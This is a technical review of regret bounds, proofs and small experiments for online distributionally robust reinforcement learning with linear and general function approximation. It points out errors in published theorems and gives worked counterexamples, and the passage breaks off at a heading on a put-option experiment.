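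In the 2024 abstract, Liu and colleagues describe We-DRIVE-U as near-optimal up to √H for every ρ in (0, 1], but their theorem covers ρ only up to 3/4. No positive lower bound can hold at ρ = 1, because there is nothing to learn there. The published version has "Near-Optimal" in its title, but in its abstract Liu and colleagues no longer state the size of the gap or the rate of the lower bound, and instead emphasise that the lower bound depends on ρ. They had already used this wording in the version they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, still say that the upper bound does not match the lower bound, and they claim optimality only in d for their own algorithm.

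### The two bounds cover different problems

We-DRIVE-U's rate requires the feature-coverage condition, which the hard instances violate at every step, even for randomised policies. In these instances, 2d of the 2d + 2 feature entries form pairs, and each pair sums to 1/(2d) along the chain. The features that any policy can reach before the last step, including those of the goal state, therefore span at most d + 2 dimensions. At the last step only two states are possible. Since the features don't span all 2d + 2 dimensions at any step, the constant κ is 0.

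The upper bound thus holds for one class of problems, and the lower bound uses problems outside it. Outside that class, 1/√K is not the right form for the best rate. The example with two indistinguishable instances showed that, for ρ below 1/2, every algorithm has regret of at least ρ(1 − ρ)/8 per episode on some problems without coverage, no matter how many episodes it runs. The factor of √H therefore doesn't measure how far We-DRIVE-U is from the best algorithm for the problems it is designed for.

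The features in the hard instances also reveal the best action. The same d factors lead to the goal in every instance, and action a has weight δ/d + ξ_{h,i}a_i on the i-th of them. Since the model assumes that the learner knows the features, an algorithm could choose the action with the largest total weight on these factors and have zero regret without any training. The argument therefore applies only to learners that ignore φ. Liu and Xu avoid this problem in their lower bound for fixed datasets, where the features are the coordinates of the action divided by d and do not contain the hidden signs.

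### A missing factor of 1 − ρ

The proof has another problem when ρ is constant. From x_h, the worst-case kernel sends the agent to the fail state with probability ρ, regardless of where it would otherwise have gone. The value of x_h is therefore 1 − ρ times an average of the values of the goal and the next state in the chain. The appendix's recursion for the shortfall keeps the factor 1 − ρ for the goal but omits it for the next state.

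With the factor restored, a mistake at step h is weighted by (1 − ρ)^{h−1}, the probability that the agent reaches that step despite the adversary. If ρ is at most 1/H, this changes only the constant, because the weight stays above 1/2 for the first H/2 steps. If ρ is constant, only about the first 1/ρ steps matter. At ρ = 1/2, even a policy that gets every sign wrong at every step loses at most d/√(2HK) on these instances. This loss decreases with H, whereas the theorem's lower bound grows like √H.

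The following construction, which is not from the literature, repairs both defects but gives a different rate. Each coordinate i has two features, one equal to 1/d when a_i = +1 and the other equal to 1/d when a_i = −1. The features now contain no signs. One of the two factors leads to the goal with probability δ + dΔ and the other with probability δ − dΔ, and the hidden sign determines which is which. Otherwise, both lead to the next state in the chain.

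A TV adversary takes probability from the goal first, because the goal has the highest value. If δ were below ρ, it could remove the whole chance of a jump under both factors, and the signs would no longer matter. Setting δ to the larger of 2ρ and 1/H prevents this. The adversary then lowers both probabilities by ρ and leaves the difference between them intact. About 1/δ steps matter, the goal is worth about min{1/ρ, H}, and the same information argument gives an average suboptimality of at least order

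d·min{1/ρ, H}^{3/2}/√K

for ρ up to 1/4 and K large enough. When ρ is at most of order 1/H, this is the stated rate of dH^{3/2}/√K. At constant ρ it is d/√K, without any dependence on H.

### Why late steps hardly count

The upper bound's dependence on H can also be removed when ρ is constant. With a fail state, the adversary can end the episode with probability ρ at every transition, so all the reward after step L adds at most (1 − ρ)^L/ρ to a robust value. With ρ = 0.2, the rewards after step 39 add less than 0.001 in total, even if the episode has a thousand steps.

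A learner can therefore run We-DRIVE-U as if the episode ended at step L and act arbitrarily afterwards. If L is about log(√K/ρ)/ρ, the steps it ignores cost at most 1/√K. When this L is smaller than H, it replaces H in the leading term, which gives

d·min{1/ρ, H}²/√K

up to logarithms, under the same coverage condition and for very large K. The saving is real only for long episodes. With ρ = 0.2 and a million episodes, it begins once H exceeds about 40.

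At constant ρ this rate is d/√K, so the second half of the conjecture, that the best rate is dH/√K, is false for problems that satisfy the coverage condition, which We-DRIVE-U's guarantee requires. The first half may still be right. If the total-variance argument worked, ignoring the late steps would change its rate to d·min{1/ρ, H}^{3/2}/√K, which matches the repaired lower bound.

The repaired instances still start every episode in one state, so they also violate the coverage condition. A lower bound for problems that satisfy this condition would need instances in which every policy gathers data in all directions but the learner still makes serious mistakes. Such a bound might not keep the factor of d. With κ of order 1/d, each factor can receive about K/d observations under any policy, which suggests an error of order √(d/K) for a single factor rather than d/√K.

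### Easier or harder than ordinary learning?

As ρ tends to 0, both the stated and the repaired lower bounds, multiplied by K, become d√(H³K). This is the lower bound for ordinary linear Markov decision processes, which LSVI-UCB++ matches, so a small uncertainty level does not make the hardest problems easier.

It does add a coverage requirement, which LSVI-UCB++ does not have. In the example without coverage, the permanent loss per episode is only about ρ/8 when ρ is small, or about 0.001 when ρ = 0.01, so the ordinary learning error is larger until K is large.

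For constant ρ, with a TV ball, a fail state and enough coverage, robust learning is easier than ordinary learning when error is measured in absolute terms. Its rate is d/√K, compared with dH^{3/2}/√K for ordinary learning, so it reaches the same error in fewer episodes by a factor of about H³, up to logarithms. Results for finitely many states are similar. Lu and colleagues note that the number of samples OPROVI-TV needs falls by nearly a factor of H as ρ approaches 1, and that this agrees with what *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* found for a generative model.

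OPROVI-TV's vanishing minimal value assumption also lets the learner ignore late steps, because the adversary can always send the agent to a state with value 0. Stopping OPROVI-TV early would reduce its sample complexity from min{H, 1/ρ}·H²SA/ε² to min{H, 1/ρ}³SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The generative-model results do not assume such a state. A large ρ reduces the sample complexity less in that setting because the process continues after the adversary sends the agent to the worst state, so later mistakes still affect the value.

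A larger ρ makes learning easier because it sets a less ambitious target. It does not make the training data more informative, and the learner still needs as many observations to estimate a transition probability. But the robust objective assumes that the agent may fail at every step, so decisions late in an episode have little effect on the robust value. With ρ = 0.2 and H = 100, two policies that agree for the first 39 steps differ by less than 0.001 in robust value, yet their expected rewards in the training environment can differ by as much as 61. A learner can therefore meet the robust target while knowing almost nothing about the last 61 steps.

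The shrinking range of values explains only part of the improvement. The bounds that keep a factor of H do not improve relative to that range as ρ grows. Dividing the new upper bound by the range, min{1/ρ, H}, leaves d·min{1/ρ, H}/√K, which still falls as ρ grows because the learner has to choose well over fewer steps.

The saving applies only to TV balls with a fail state. Without a fail state, or with a chi-square ball, robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning.

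## How far do the guarantees extend beyond greedy value iteration with linear features?

The algorithms described so far are for a single agent, play the action with the largest estimated Q-value, confine the adversary to a ball and rely on known linear features. Since late 2025, several papers have relaxed these restrictions. Some of the extensions hold under the assumptions already discussed, and one holds under fewer assumptions than its paper makes. The proof of the most ambitious extension, to general function classes, does not establish the full result claimed.

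### A softmax policy near a reference

Finding the largest Q-value is easy with four actions but hard when an action is a vector of motor torques. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the maximum with a softer rule. They fix a reference policy π^ref, which could be an established treatment protocol, and charge the agent for departing from it:

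Ṽ_h^{π,ρ}(s) = inf over P in U^ρ(P⁰) of E[ Σ_{t=h}^{H} ( r_t(s_t, a_t) − (1/η) KL(π_t(· | s_t), π_t^ref(· | s_t)) ) | s_h = s ].

A small η keeps the policy close to the reference. The Bellman equation for the Q-function does not change, because the charge depends only on how the agent picks its action. Maximising the average Q-value minus the charge gives

π_h(a | s) ∝ π_h^ref(a | s) exp(η Q_h(s, a)) and V_h(s) = (1/η) log E_{a∼π^ref}[exp(η Q_h(s, a))].

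Their algorithm, DR-RPO, estimates Q̂ with the same regressions and bonus as DR-LSVI-UCB but applies these two formulas instead of taking the maximum. (The printed pseudocode takes the policy from the previous episode's Q̂, but the usual optimism argument requires the current one.) DR-RPO is closer to value iteration with a soft maximum than to policy optimisation, the name Gu and colleagues give it, because every update starts again from π^ref rather than from the latest policy. With continuous actions, the learner replaces the maximum with an integral, which it can approximate by sampling actions from π^ref.

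DR-RPO keeps the d-rectangular linear model, the known rewards, the fail state and the feature-coverage condition. In their discussion, Gu and colleagues give an average suboptimality of order d²H²/√K for κ of order 1/d. This is the published rate of DR-LSVI-UCB with an extra logarithm of the size of the action space. Their theorem states the bound as d²H²/(κ√K), which would be d³H²/√K for that κ. However, the earlier analysis with their β of order dH gives dH²/(κ√K), which agrees with the rate in their discussion.

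The bound applies to the gap in the regularised value Ṽ, so even a learner that maximises Ṽ exactly may fall short of the best robust policy. In the two-step example with ρ = 0.2, the gamble has a robust value of 0.7 and the sure payment has 0.8. With a uniform reference and η = 1, the optimal regularised policy takes the sure payment with probability 0.52 and loses about 0.05 per episode in ordinary robust value. With η = 50, the probability rises to 0.993 and the loss falls below 0.001. With A actions and a uniform reference, the regularisation penalty for a deterministic policy is at most (log A)/η per step, so the best regularised policy is within H(log A)/η of the best robust value. For H = 10 and four actions, η must be at least about 139 for this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

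Gu and colleagues also state a general bound, without the coverage condition, in which the accumulated bonus limits the suboptimality. This bound fails because the linearity proof they reuse assumes that no state is worth less than the fail state, but the penalty for deviating from the reference policy can make values negative. Suppose an episode has two steps, and training leads from the start to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, with equal probability. A further state x never occurs in training, and neither of its two actions earns any reward. The first action shares its feature with the visited state worth 0, so its bonus shrinks. The second has a feature of its own, so its estimate stays at the cap of 1. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, the learner's policy at x converges to choosing the second action with probability 0.73, which carries a penalty of 0.11. The value of x under this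 policy is therefore −0.11, which makes x a better target for the adversary than the fail state. The learner loses 0.11ρ per episode indefinitely, while the average bonus at the pairs it visits tends to 0. Under the coverage condition, all bonuses shrink, so this example does not affect the explicit rate.

### Paying for distance instead of staying in a ball

DR-RPO also covers a second kind of robust problem, in which the adversary may choose any factor distributions but pays for moving them. With a price σ per unit of TV distance, and without the policy charges, the Bellman equation is

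Q_h^{π,σ}(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + inf over μ_1, …, μ_d of Σ_i φ_i(s, a) { E_{μ_i}[V_{h+1}^{π,σ}] + σ TV(μ_i, μ_{h,i}⁰) }.

A large σ means a weak adversary, the opposite of a large ρ. In every deployment environment that keeps the features and changes the factors, the definition guarantees that the policy earns at least its penalised value minus σ times the expected total distance along the trajectory. A designer therefore doesn't need to set a hard limit on how far the environment may shift, but does need to choose σ, in units of reward.

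The infimum has a simpler form than for a ball. Moving a unit of probability from a state worth v to a fail state worth 0 costs the adversary σ and lowers the agent's value by v. The move pays off exactly when v > σ, so each term in braces has the minimum

E_{μ_{h,i}⁰}[min(V, σ)].

This is the dual objective for the TV ball, with the truncation level fixed at σ and the −ρα term removed. In an example of how the adversary behaves, the next states are worth 4 and 2 with equal probability.

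| Price σ | Probability moved to the fail state | Expected next value | Payment | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The learner no longer has to search for a truncation level, so it needs only one regression per step. For this problem, Gu and colleagues prove the same d²H²/√K bound under the same coverage condition, using the same bonus of d separate terms.

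Neither the condition nor the special bonus is necessary here. The following argument is not from the literature, but it uses only steps already given. Every factor has the same truncation level, so the sum over factors collapses:

Σ_i φ_i(s, a) E_{μ_{h,i}⁰}[min(V, σ)] = E_{s′∼P_h⁰(·|s,a)}[min(V(s′), σ)].

The penalised value depends on the nominal kernel alone, not on how the model splits the kernel into factors. The two instances that training could not distinguish under a TV ball now have the same values, so the learner does not need to tell them apart. LSVI-UCB can solve the problem if it regresses on min(V̂, σ) and uses its ordinary bonus. Truncation preserves the order of two value functions and never widens the gap between them, so the optimism argument and the recursion go through. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the bonuses for any features. For the penalised problem without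 policy charges, the average suboptimality is of order

d^{3/2}H·min{σ, H}/√K

up to logarithms, with a fail state but no coverage condition.

Penalties remove the need to identify the factors, but they don't solve support shift, so the fail state is still needed. Without one, the truncation level is σ plus the lowest value of V, which may occur at a state that training never visits. In the hard two-state example, with p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the wrong action in the unvisited state lowers the starting value from 1.95 to 1.65.

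### Several agents

In a robust Markov game, n players act at the same time, and their joint action determines the next state and each player's reward. Zheng and Lin give every player i its own uncertainty level ρ_i and a d-rectangular TV set, with features that depend on the joint action. Each player evaluates a joint policy under its own worst-case kernel, so two players may prepare for different environments.

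The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player gains by switching to a policy of its own while the others keep theirs. The players' actions may be correlated, as if a mediator drew a joint action and told each player its part. Regret measures the largest gain from switching:

Regret(K) = max_i Σ_k [ V_{i,1}^{†,π^k}(s_1^k) − V_{i,1}^{π^k}(s_1^k) ],

where all values are robust and † marks player i's best response to the other players' part of π^k. With one player, this is the usual robust regret. Zheng and Lin extend the lower bound of order ρHK to two players and avoid it by making the vanishing minimal value assumption for every player, step and policy.

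Zheng and Lin's algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, runs the usual regressions for each player and then computes an equilibrium of the estimated Q-values at each state. The covering argument behind β requires that small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the value functions. A maximum meets this requirement, but an equilibrium may not, because two games whose payoffs differ by an arbitrarily small amount can have unique equilibria whose values differ by 1. Zheng and Lin therefore round the payoffs to a finite grid and solve the rounded game, whose equilibrium is almost an equilibrium of the original game.

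They cap the estimates at min{H, 1/ρ_i} and set β_i to order √(nd)·min{H, 1/ρ_i}. With one player, this is DR-LSVI-UCB with the cap and the smaller β derived by hand in earlier sections. The regret they state is of order

dH·min{H, 1/min_i ρ_i}·√K,

where the notation hides logarithms and the number of players. The player with the smallest uncertainty level determines the bound, because that player's values have the largest range. Zheng and Lin suggest that players should therefore share a common attitude to risk if they want to learn quickly.

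Like the single-agent bounds, this rate requires control over the accumulated bonuses, and Zheng and Lin prove that these can grow in proportion to K even with three states, two actions and two steps. They propose three conditions to exclude such cases:

- The feature map sends no full-dimensional set of state–action pairs into fewer than d dimensions.
- Whenever d pairs have linearly independent features, the sum of their matrices φφᵀ has smallest eigenvalue at least a constant c.
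- The next state has a probability density in training.

They present these conditions as independent of the policy. But if the state–action pairs fill a region of positive volume and d ≥ 2, the first two contradict each other. If we divide the possible feature vectors into finitely many tiny cells, at least one cell contains the features of a set of pairs with positive volume. By the first condition, that cell contains d linearly independent vectors. These vectors are almost equal, so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of their outer products is almost 0, which violates the second condition.

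The rate follows from the older feature-coverage condition with κ of order 1/d, by summing the bonuses directly as before. Some coverage condition is unavoidable in games too, because a single-agent problem is the special case in which the other players have no choices to make.

### Candidate functions instead of features

Ghosh, Atia and Wang drop the linear model in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. The learner has a class of candidate Q-functions, such as neural networks of a given size. The class must be complete, meaning that the robust backup of any candidate for step h + 1 is a candidate for step h. The transitions are otherwise arbitrary, and the theory uses a separate ball at every state–action pair.

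The number of episodes needed depends on how well past data predict future errors. For a candidate f, the robust Bellman residual f_h − T_h f_{h+1} is the error of one backup. A residual may average nearly 0 over everything the learner has seen and still be large somewhere new. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. A distribution μ over state–action pairs is ε-independent of μ_1, …, μ_n if some residual ξ satisfies

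|E_μ[ξ]| > ε + √( Σ_i E_{μ_i}[ξ]² ).

The dimension D is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which each is independent of its predecessors in this sense, at some level above ε, maximized over steps. The sequence can include only distributions that the candidates' greedy policies produce in training. If the residuals are linear in d features, D is of order d up to logarithmic factors.

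The algorithm, RFL-φ, has three steps (φ denotes a divergence here, not a feature map). First, it learns the dual variables as functions. For a TV ball with a fail state, it chooses a truncation function g that maximises the average of min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − ρg(s, a) over the data. If the class of functions g is rich enough, maximising the average also maximises each term, which gives the best truncation level at each state-action pair. Second, it builds a confidence set, keeping a candidate f if, at every step h, f_h fits the estimated backup of f_{h+1} almost as well as any other candidate would. Third, it picks the function in this set with the highest value at the start and plays greedily with respect to it for one episode. Choosing a whole function this way makes the algorithm optimistic without adding bonuses at individual state-action pairs.

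The stated regret is of order H·B·√(D·L·K), where L is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and B bounds the dual loss. For d-rectangular linear problems with TV balls, the paper takes B = H·min{H, 1/ρ} and both D and L of order d, which gives

dH²·min{H, 1/ρ}·√K.

This bound is larger than We-DRIVE-U's leading term by a factor of H, but it requires no coverage condition. If correct, it would remove the main restriction on the earlier guarantees.

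### A Kullback–Leibler bound that vanishes

For KL balls, the paper sets B = Hρ. Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of H⁵ρ²DL/ε² training steps, a number that tends to 0 as ρ does. But at ρ = 0 the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which still requires data to solve.

The mistake is in B. The KL dual loss is λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] + λρ, and only its second term is proportional to ρ. With H = 10 and ρ = 0.01, the claimed bound on the loss is of order 0.1, but if every next state has value 5, the first term is −5 for any λ. The form of the dual that RFL-φ fits to individual transitions is even worse, because at the optimum it contains λ times the ratio of the worst-case probability to the nominal probability of the observed next state, and this ratio can be very large for rare states.

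The paper's comparison table shows the conflict. For finite problems, it lists an upper bound of order H⁵ρ²S²A²/ε² and a lower bound from other work of order H⁵SA/(p_min ρ²ε²). With SA = 4, p_min = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the upper bound is 25,000 times smaller than the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Errors under the wrong kernel

A deeper problem affects the proof for every divergence. The proof's first lemma relates the overestimate of a policy's robust value to the sum of the average residuals along an episode. The derivation obtains this relation under a worst-case kernel, but the lemma states it under the nominal kernel without a factor to account for the difference.

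With chi-square or KL balls, the missing factor can be exponential in H. One example is a chain in which each state leads in training to the next state or to a good absorbing state, each with probability 1/2. Only the good state gives a reward before the last step. At step H − 1, the end of the chain, one action reaches a final reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, and the learner does not know which action is better. A chi-square ball of radius 1 is just large enough for the adversary to keep the agent on the chain at every step. At the end, the adversary can lower the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0, so the robust value at the start is 0.6 with the right action and 0 with the wrong one.

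In each training episode, the agent reaches the end of the chain with probability 2^{−(H−2)}. For H = 60, there is still a 37% chance that it has never reached the end after 2⁵⁸ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) episodes. Its average suboptimality is then above 0.1 in at least one of the two versions of the problem. The regret bound of *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* for finite problems is polynomial in H, S and A, and implies an average suboptimality of at most about 0.002 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. The discrepancy grows with H, so no constant can make the bound hold.

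The example agrees with He and colleagues' lower bound of order √(C_vr K), where C_vr compares how often the agent visits a state in the worst case and in training. In the example, C_vr is at least 2⁵⁸. C_vr is not polynomial in S, H and A in general, although the RFL-φ paper states that it is when comparing its chi-square bound favourably with He and colleagues' upper bound.

The lemma also fails for TV balls with a fail state, although these are easier to handle because the worst case makes no other state more likely. Errors of opposite sign can cancel under the training kernel but not under the worst-case kernel. Suppose the start leads to states x and y with probability 1/2 each, their true values are 0.9 and 0.1, and a candidate assigns 0.5 to both. The average residual in training is 0. With ρ = 0.3, the candidate's starting value is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, but the true robust value is 0.2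 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23, so the candidate overestimates it by 0.12.

The proof also treats the data for the dual functions as if they came from the current policy, although most come from earlier policies. A truncation function that is accurate on old data may be inaccurate at the state-action pairs a new policy reaches.

The proof seems repairable for (s,a)-rectangular TV balls with a fail state. The overestimate is at most the sum of the average absolute residuals in training, and these cannot cancel. A version of the dimension defined on single state–action pairs, which the paper also mentions, could control them. The proof would also have to account for errors in the dual functions at newly visited pairs.

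### The linear claim

Such a repair would not save the claim for d-rectangular problems, because RFL-φ learns one truncation level per state–action pair, while a d-rectangular set has one per factor. The paper argues that the level at a pair can be the feature-weighted average of the factors' levels. In the worked example with features (0.3, 0.7) and ρ = 0.3, the factors' best levels are 4 and 2, so their weighted average is 2.6. Truncating at 2.6 gives

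0.29 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 2 − 0.3 × 2.6 = 0.974.

The d-rectangular value is 1.10. A single level gives at most 0.98, reached at level 2, which is the value for a ball around the whole mixture.

A better choice of functions would not help. For every ρ below 1/2, any algorithm loses at least ρ(1 − ρ)/8 per episode in one of the two instances that produce identical training data. So no algorithm can guarantee regret proportional to √K for d-rectangular TV sets without a coverage condition. RFL-φ would compute values using a ball around each whole transition distribution, which gives state u a value of 0.2 in both instances. In instance B, where the correct value is 0.35, it would choose the wrong first action and lose 0.0525 per episode.

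Changing the uncertainty set to match the algorithm creates a different problem, because balls around whole transition distributions generally destroy linearity, and the linear class is then no longer complete. The paper notes that its linear rates hold for problems of small robust Bellman–Eluder dimension and do not show that every linear robust problem is learnable. This caveat does not exclude the two instances, because they satisfy the linear model, and the paper's linear theorem derives the small dimension from that model.

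### An explicit coverage factor

In September 2026, the same group extended the approach to games in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026), which replaces the dimension with a robust decoupling coefficient D_c. Roughly, D_c is the smallest number for which small squared residuals on past training data guarantee small errors in the players' robust values. The definition compares nominal data directly with robust values, so the coefficient can account for the change of kernel that the earlier lemma omitted, but it may then be enormous.

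Their bounds for TV sets also contain an explicit coverage factor C_cov, which they call a robust-to-nominal concentrability coefficient and use to express the mismatch between training and the worst case. The number of training steps for an error of ε is of order

max{ H²D_c², C_cov² H⁷ min{H, 1/ρ_min}⁴ L } / ε²,

where ρ_min is the smallest of the players' uncertainty levels. The linear TV bound contains C_cov as well, so the guarantee no longer claims to do without coverage. Ghosh and colleagues also measure the error of the dual functions under the mixture of past policies that generated the data. And their KL bound uses a factor of max{1, ρ_max⁴}, with ρ_max the largest uncertainty level, which no longer vanishes as ρ tends to 0.

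The chi-square and KL bounds still have no coverage factor. For finite problems, Ghosh and colleagues take D_c to be of order S times the number of joint actions, which makes these bounds polynomial. The chain is a game with one active player, so it contradicts these polynomial bounds as well. The definition of D_c instead gives an exponentially large value on the chain, which makes the bounds weak there.

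They describe the result as having no explicit dependence on the number of states, but L now includes the logarithm of the number of deterministic joint policies. If all such policies are allowed in a finite problem, this term equals SH times the logarithm of the number of joint actions. For the machine with 20 sensors, four joint actions and H = 10, it is about 14.5 million. The algorithm also evaluates each of these policies before every episode, so it is useful for studying how much data is needed but is not a practical method. A smaller policy class would reduce both L and the amount of computation, but the learner would then compete only with policies in that class.

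### Logistic transition models

A different kind of model suits the KL adversary better than linear features do. In a multinomial logistic model, the probability of the next state is

P_h⁰(s′ | s, a) ∝ exp(⟨ψ(s, a, s′), w_h⟩),

with known features ψ and unknown weights w_h. The KL adversary's reweighting by exp(−V(s′)/λ) then has the same effect as adding V(s′) as a feature with weight −1/λ, so the worst case is again multinomial logistic.

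Suppose two equally likely next states are worth 4 and 2, and the KL radius is 0.3. The optimal λ is then about 1.07, so the adversary lowers the log-odds of the better state from 0 to −2/1.07, or about −1.87. The probability of that state falls from 0.5 to about 0.134, and the expected value is 2.27, as in the earlier comparison of the three balls.

This closure differs from the linearity of d-rectangular problems. The best λ generally varies between state–action pairs, so no single weight on the extra feature describes the worst case for all of them, and the robust Q-function need not be linear in any features the learner knows. The logistic form also doesn't help with rare states by itself. Every transition in the chain is already logistic over the states it can reach, but without features that link the last decision to more common ones, the learner can't learn about that decision until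 the agent reaches it.

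## What do the experiments show?

The published experiments on online robust learning with linear features use two small test problems, a five-state process and an option to sell an asset. In both, robust learners earn more than LSVI-UCB once the environment has shifted far enough in a harmful direction. The experiments compare policies after 100 or 200 episodes and do not measure how the error depends on d, H or K.

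### The five-state problem

Liu and Xu designed the first problem, which has three steps, four features and states x₁ to x₅. Every episode starts in x₁. The goal state x₅ pays 1 per step and the agent never leaves it, while x₄ is a fail state. An action a is a list of four signs, so there are 16 actions. In x₁, x₂ and x₃, it puts weight

w(a) = 0.3 + ⟨ξ, a⟩

on a factor that leads to the goal. The remaining weight takes the agent from x₁ to x₂ or from x₂ to x₃, apart from a 0.001 chance of failure. The first step pays nothing, and x₂ and x₃ pay w(a).

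The four entries of ξ are equal and add up to b, which is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The weight w(a) therefore ranges from 0.3 − b, when all signs are negative, to 0.3 + b, when all are positive. (Liu and Xu print 1/b for each entry, which would give probabilities above 1. Gu and colleagues, who reuse the problem, print b/4.)

The target environments change only the first transition. The goal factor leads to the fail state with probability q, which shifts the factor by q in TV distance and the transition by q·w(a). Choosing all positive signs remains best after the first step. At the first step, this choice gives the best chance of reaching the goal but is also affected most by the shift.

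Liu and Xu present their results as curves. The problem is small enough to work out exactly what each first action earns when the later actions are optimal:

| b | Signs of the first action | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all positive | 1.42 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | all negative | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | all positive | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | all negative | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
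| 0.3 | all positive | 1.78 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | all negative | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

All positive signs are best in training, but all negative signs become better once q exceeds 0.48, 0.375 or 0.28 for the three values of b. Liu and Xu's printed formula gives thresholds of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which don't match the features and rewards they define.

### Results for the three value-iteration algorithms

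Liu and Xu train LSVI-UCB and DR-LSVI-UCB for 100 episodes and test each policy for another 100. LSVI-UCB gets more reward than DR-LSVI-UCB when the shift is small and significantly less when it is moderate or large. This matches the table if LSVI-UCB has learned to start with all positive signs and DR-LSVI-UCB with all negative ones.

Liu and colleagues repeat the test with 200 training episodes and add We-DRIVE-U, which gets more reward than DR-LSVI-UCB in most cases. They conclude that We-DRIVE-U is more robust to perturbation. But the two algorithms have the same objective, and at the uncertainty level used here, their optimal first action is the same for every b. Any difference must come from how much each has learned after 200 episodes, which depends on the settings of both.

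Liu and Xu also vary the uncertainty level over 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and report that DR-LSVI-UCB gradually becomes more robust. But the optimal robust policy changes at most once over these levels. It changes between 0.4 and 0.5 for b = 0.1, between 0.3 and 0.4 for b = 0.2, and not at all for b = 0.3. The gradual improvement therefore suggests that the learned policies had not yet converged.

The differences can also be small relative to the noise. For b = 0.1, the expected rewards of the two first actions differ by at most about 0.21, and an average over 100 test episodes has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07.

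### The learner knows where the shift will occur

In Liu and Xu's main experiments, only the goal factor at the first step has a positive uncertainty level, 0.5. The target environments perturb exactly this factor, so the result depends on knowing in advance where the shift will occur.

If every factor had the same level ρ, as in the theorems, the adversary at the first step would reduce the values of reaching the goal and x₂ by the same fraction, apart from the 0.001 chance of failure. With b = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the goal is worth 1.5 at the second step and x₂ is worth 1.02, and the adversary halves both. The goal remains the better destination, so all positive signs remain the best first action. The same holds for all three values of b and every ρ below 1. With a uniform uncertainty level, the optimal robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy, and a perfect robust learner would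 do no better than LSVI-UCB in any target environment.

The experiment shows that the regressions and the dual maximisation can find a cautious policy from data when the designer has specified the right uncertainty set, but not that a generic TV set protects against a shift whose location is unknown. The cautious policy still does well in target environments with q above 0.5, which lie outside the uncertainty set, only because a larger q makes the same shift more severe.

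### The bonuses must have been smaller than in the theory

With d = 4, H = 3, K = 100 and a failure probability of 0.05, the published formula for DR-LSVI-UCB gives a β of about 40 if its unspecified constant is 1. With at most 100 visits, each bonus would be at least 4. The estimated values cannot exceed 3, so every action outside the fail state would stay tied at the upper limit throughout training, and the learner would choose among them only by its tie-breaking rule. DR-LSVI-UCB therefore needs a much smaller bonus to learn anything in 100 episodes.

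We-DRIVE-U's switch counts point the same way. Liu and colleagues report the average number of policy switches in 200 episodes over 10 replications:

| b | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 23.8 |
| 0.2 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.3 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 24.8 |

The paper's text gives an uncertainty level of 0.5, which is not among these columns. The count is 200 for each of the other two algorithms, although their actions may not change in every episode.

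We-DRIVE-U made 24 switches, well within its theoretical limit of about 130. But with the variance margins the theory prescribes, and constants of 1, every observation would have a weight of at most 1/1,728. The determinants that trigger an update could then double at most four times in total over 200 episodes, so the implementation must have used smaller margins. The experiment confirms that a tuned version of the algorithm can learn a good policy in this problem while updating rarely.

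The guarantees are vacuous at this scale. No policy can earn more than 2 in this problem, but after 200 episodes, the term for the randomness of transitions in We-DRIVE-U's general bound is about 2.3 before adding any bonuses.

### DR-RPO and its reference policy

Gu and colleagues test DR-RPO, the softmax algorithm that stays near a reference policy, on the same five states. They train it for 100 episodes with η = 100 and a uniformly random reference policy. They compare it with LSVI-UCB, DR-LSVI-UCB and two non-robust policy-optimisation methods, OPPO and Optimistic NPG. DR-RPO outperforms the three non-robust methods under large shifts, and it roughly matches or slightly outperforms DR-LSVI-UCB. It also gets a much higher reward than the reference policy. For b = 0.3, random actions get a reward of about 1.17 at q = 0 and 0.57 at q = 1, so the ordinary optimal policy is hardly better than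 random actions under the largest shift.

DR-RPO's advantage over the non-robust methods becomes clearer as b grows. We expect this from the exact values, since the benefit of a cautious first action at q = 1 rises from 0.21 to 0.86. Raising η, which lets the policy move further from the reference, also improves performance.

A third comparison changes the reference policy. One alternative always starts with all negative signs, which is the best first action under large shifts. Gu and colleagues find that such a reference generally improves robustness, especially at low ρ. However, DR-RPO multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(ηQ), so it can never choose an action that has probability 0 under the reference. With this reference, DR-RPO always starts with all negative signs regardless of what it learns, so the designer has chosen the robust first action in advance.

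The experiments also test the version in which the adversary incurs a penalty of σ per unit of TV distance, with σ = 0.1, 1 and 2. DR-RPO outperforms the non-robust methods at all three values of σ. At σ = 2, robustness to changes in the transitions can't explain this, because the adversary gains only by moving probability away from states worth more than σ, and no next state in this problem is worth more than 2. Capping the values at 2 doesn't affect the regressions either, because the algorithm already limits its second-step estimates to 2. The advantage at σ = 2 must come from something else, such as the softmax policy, the form of the bonus or incomplete training.

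### The put option

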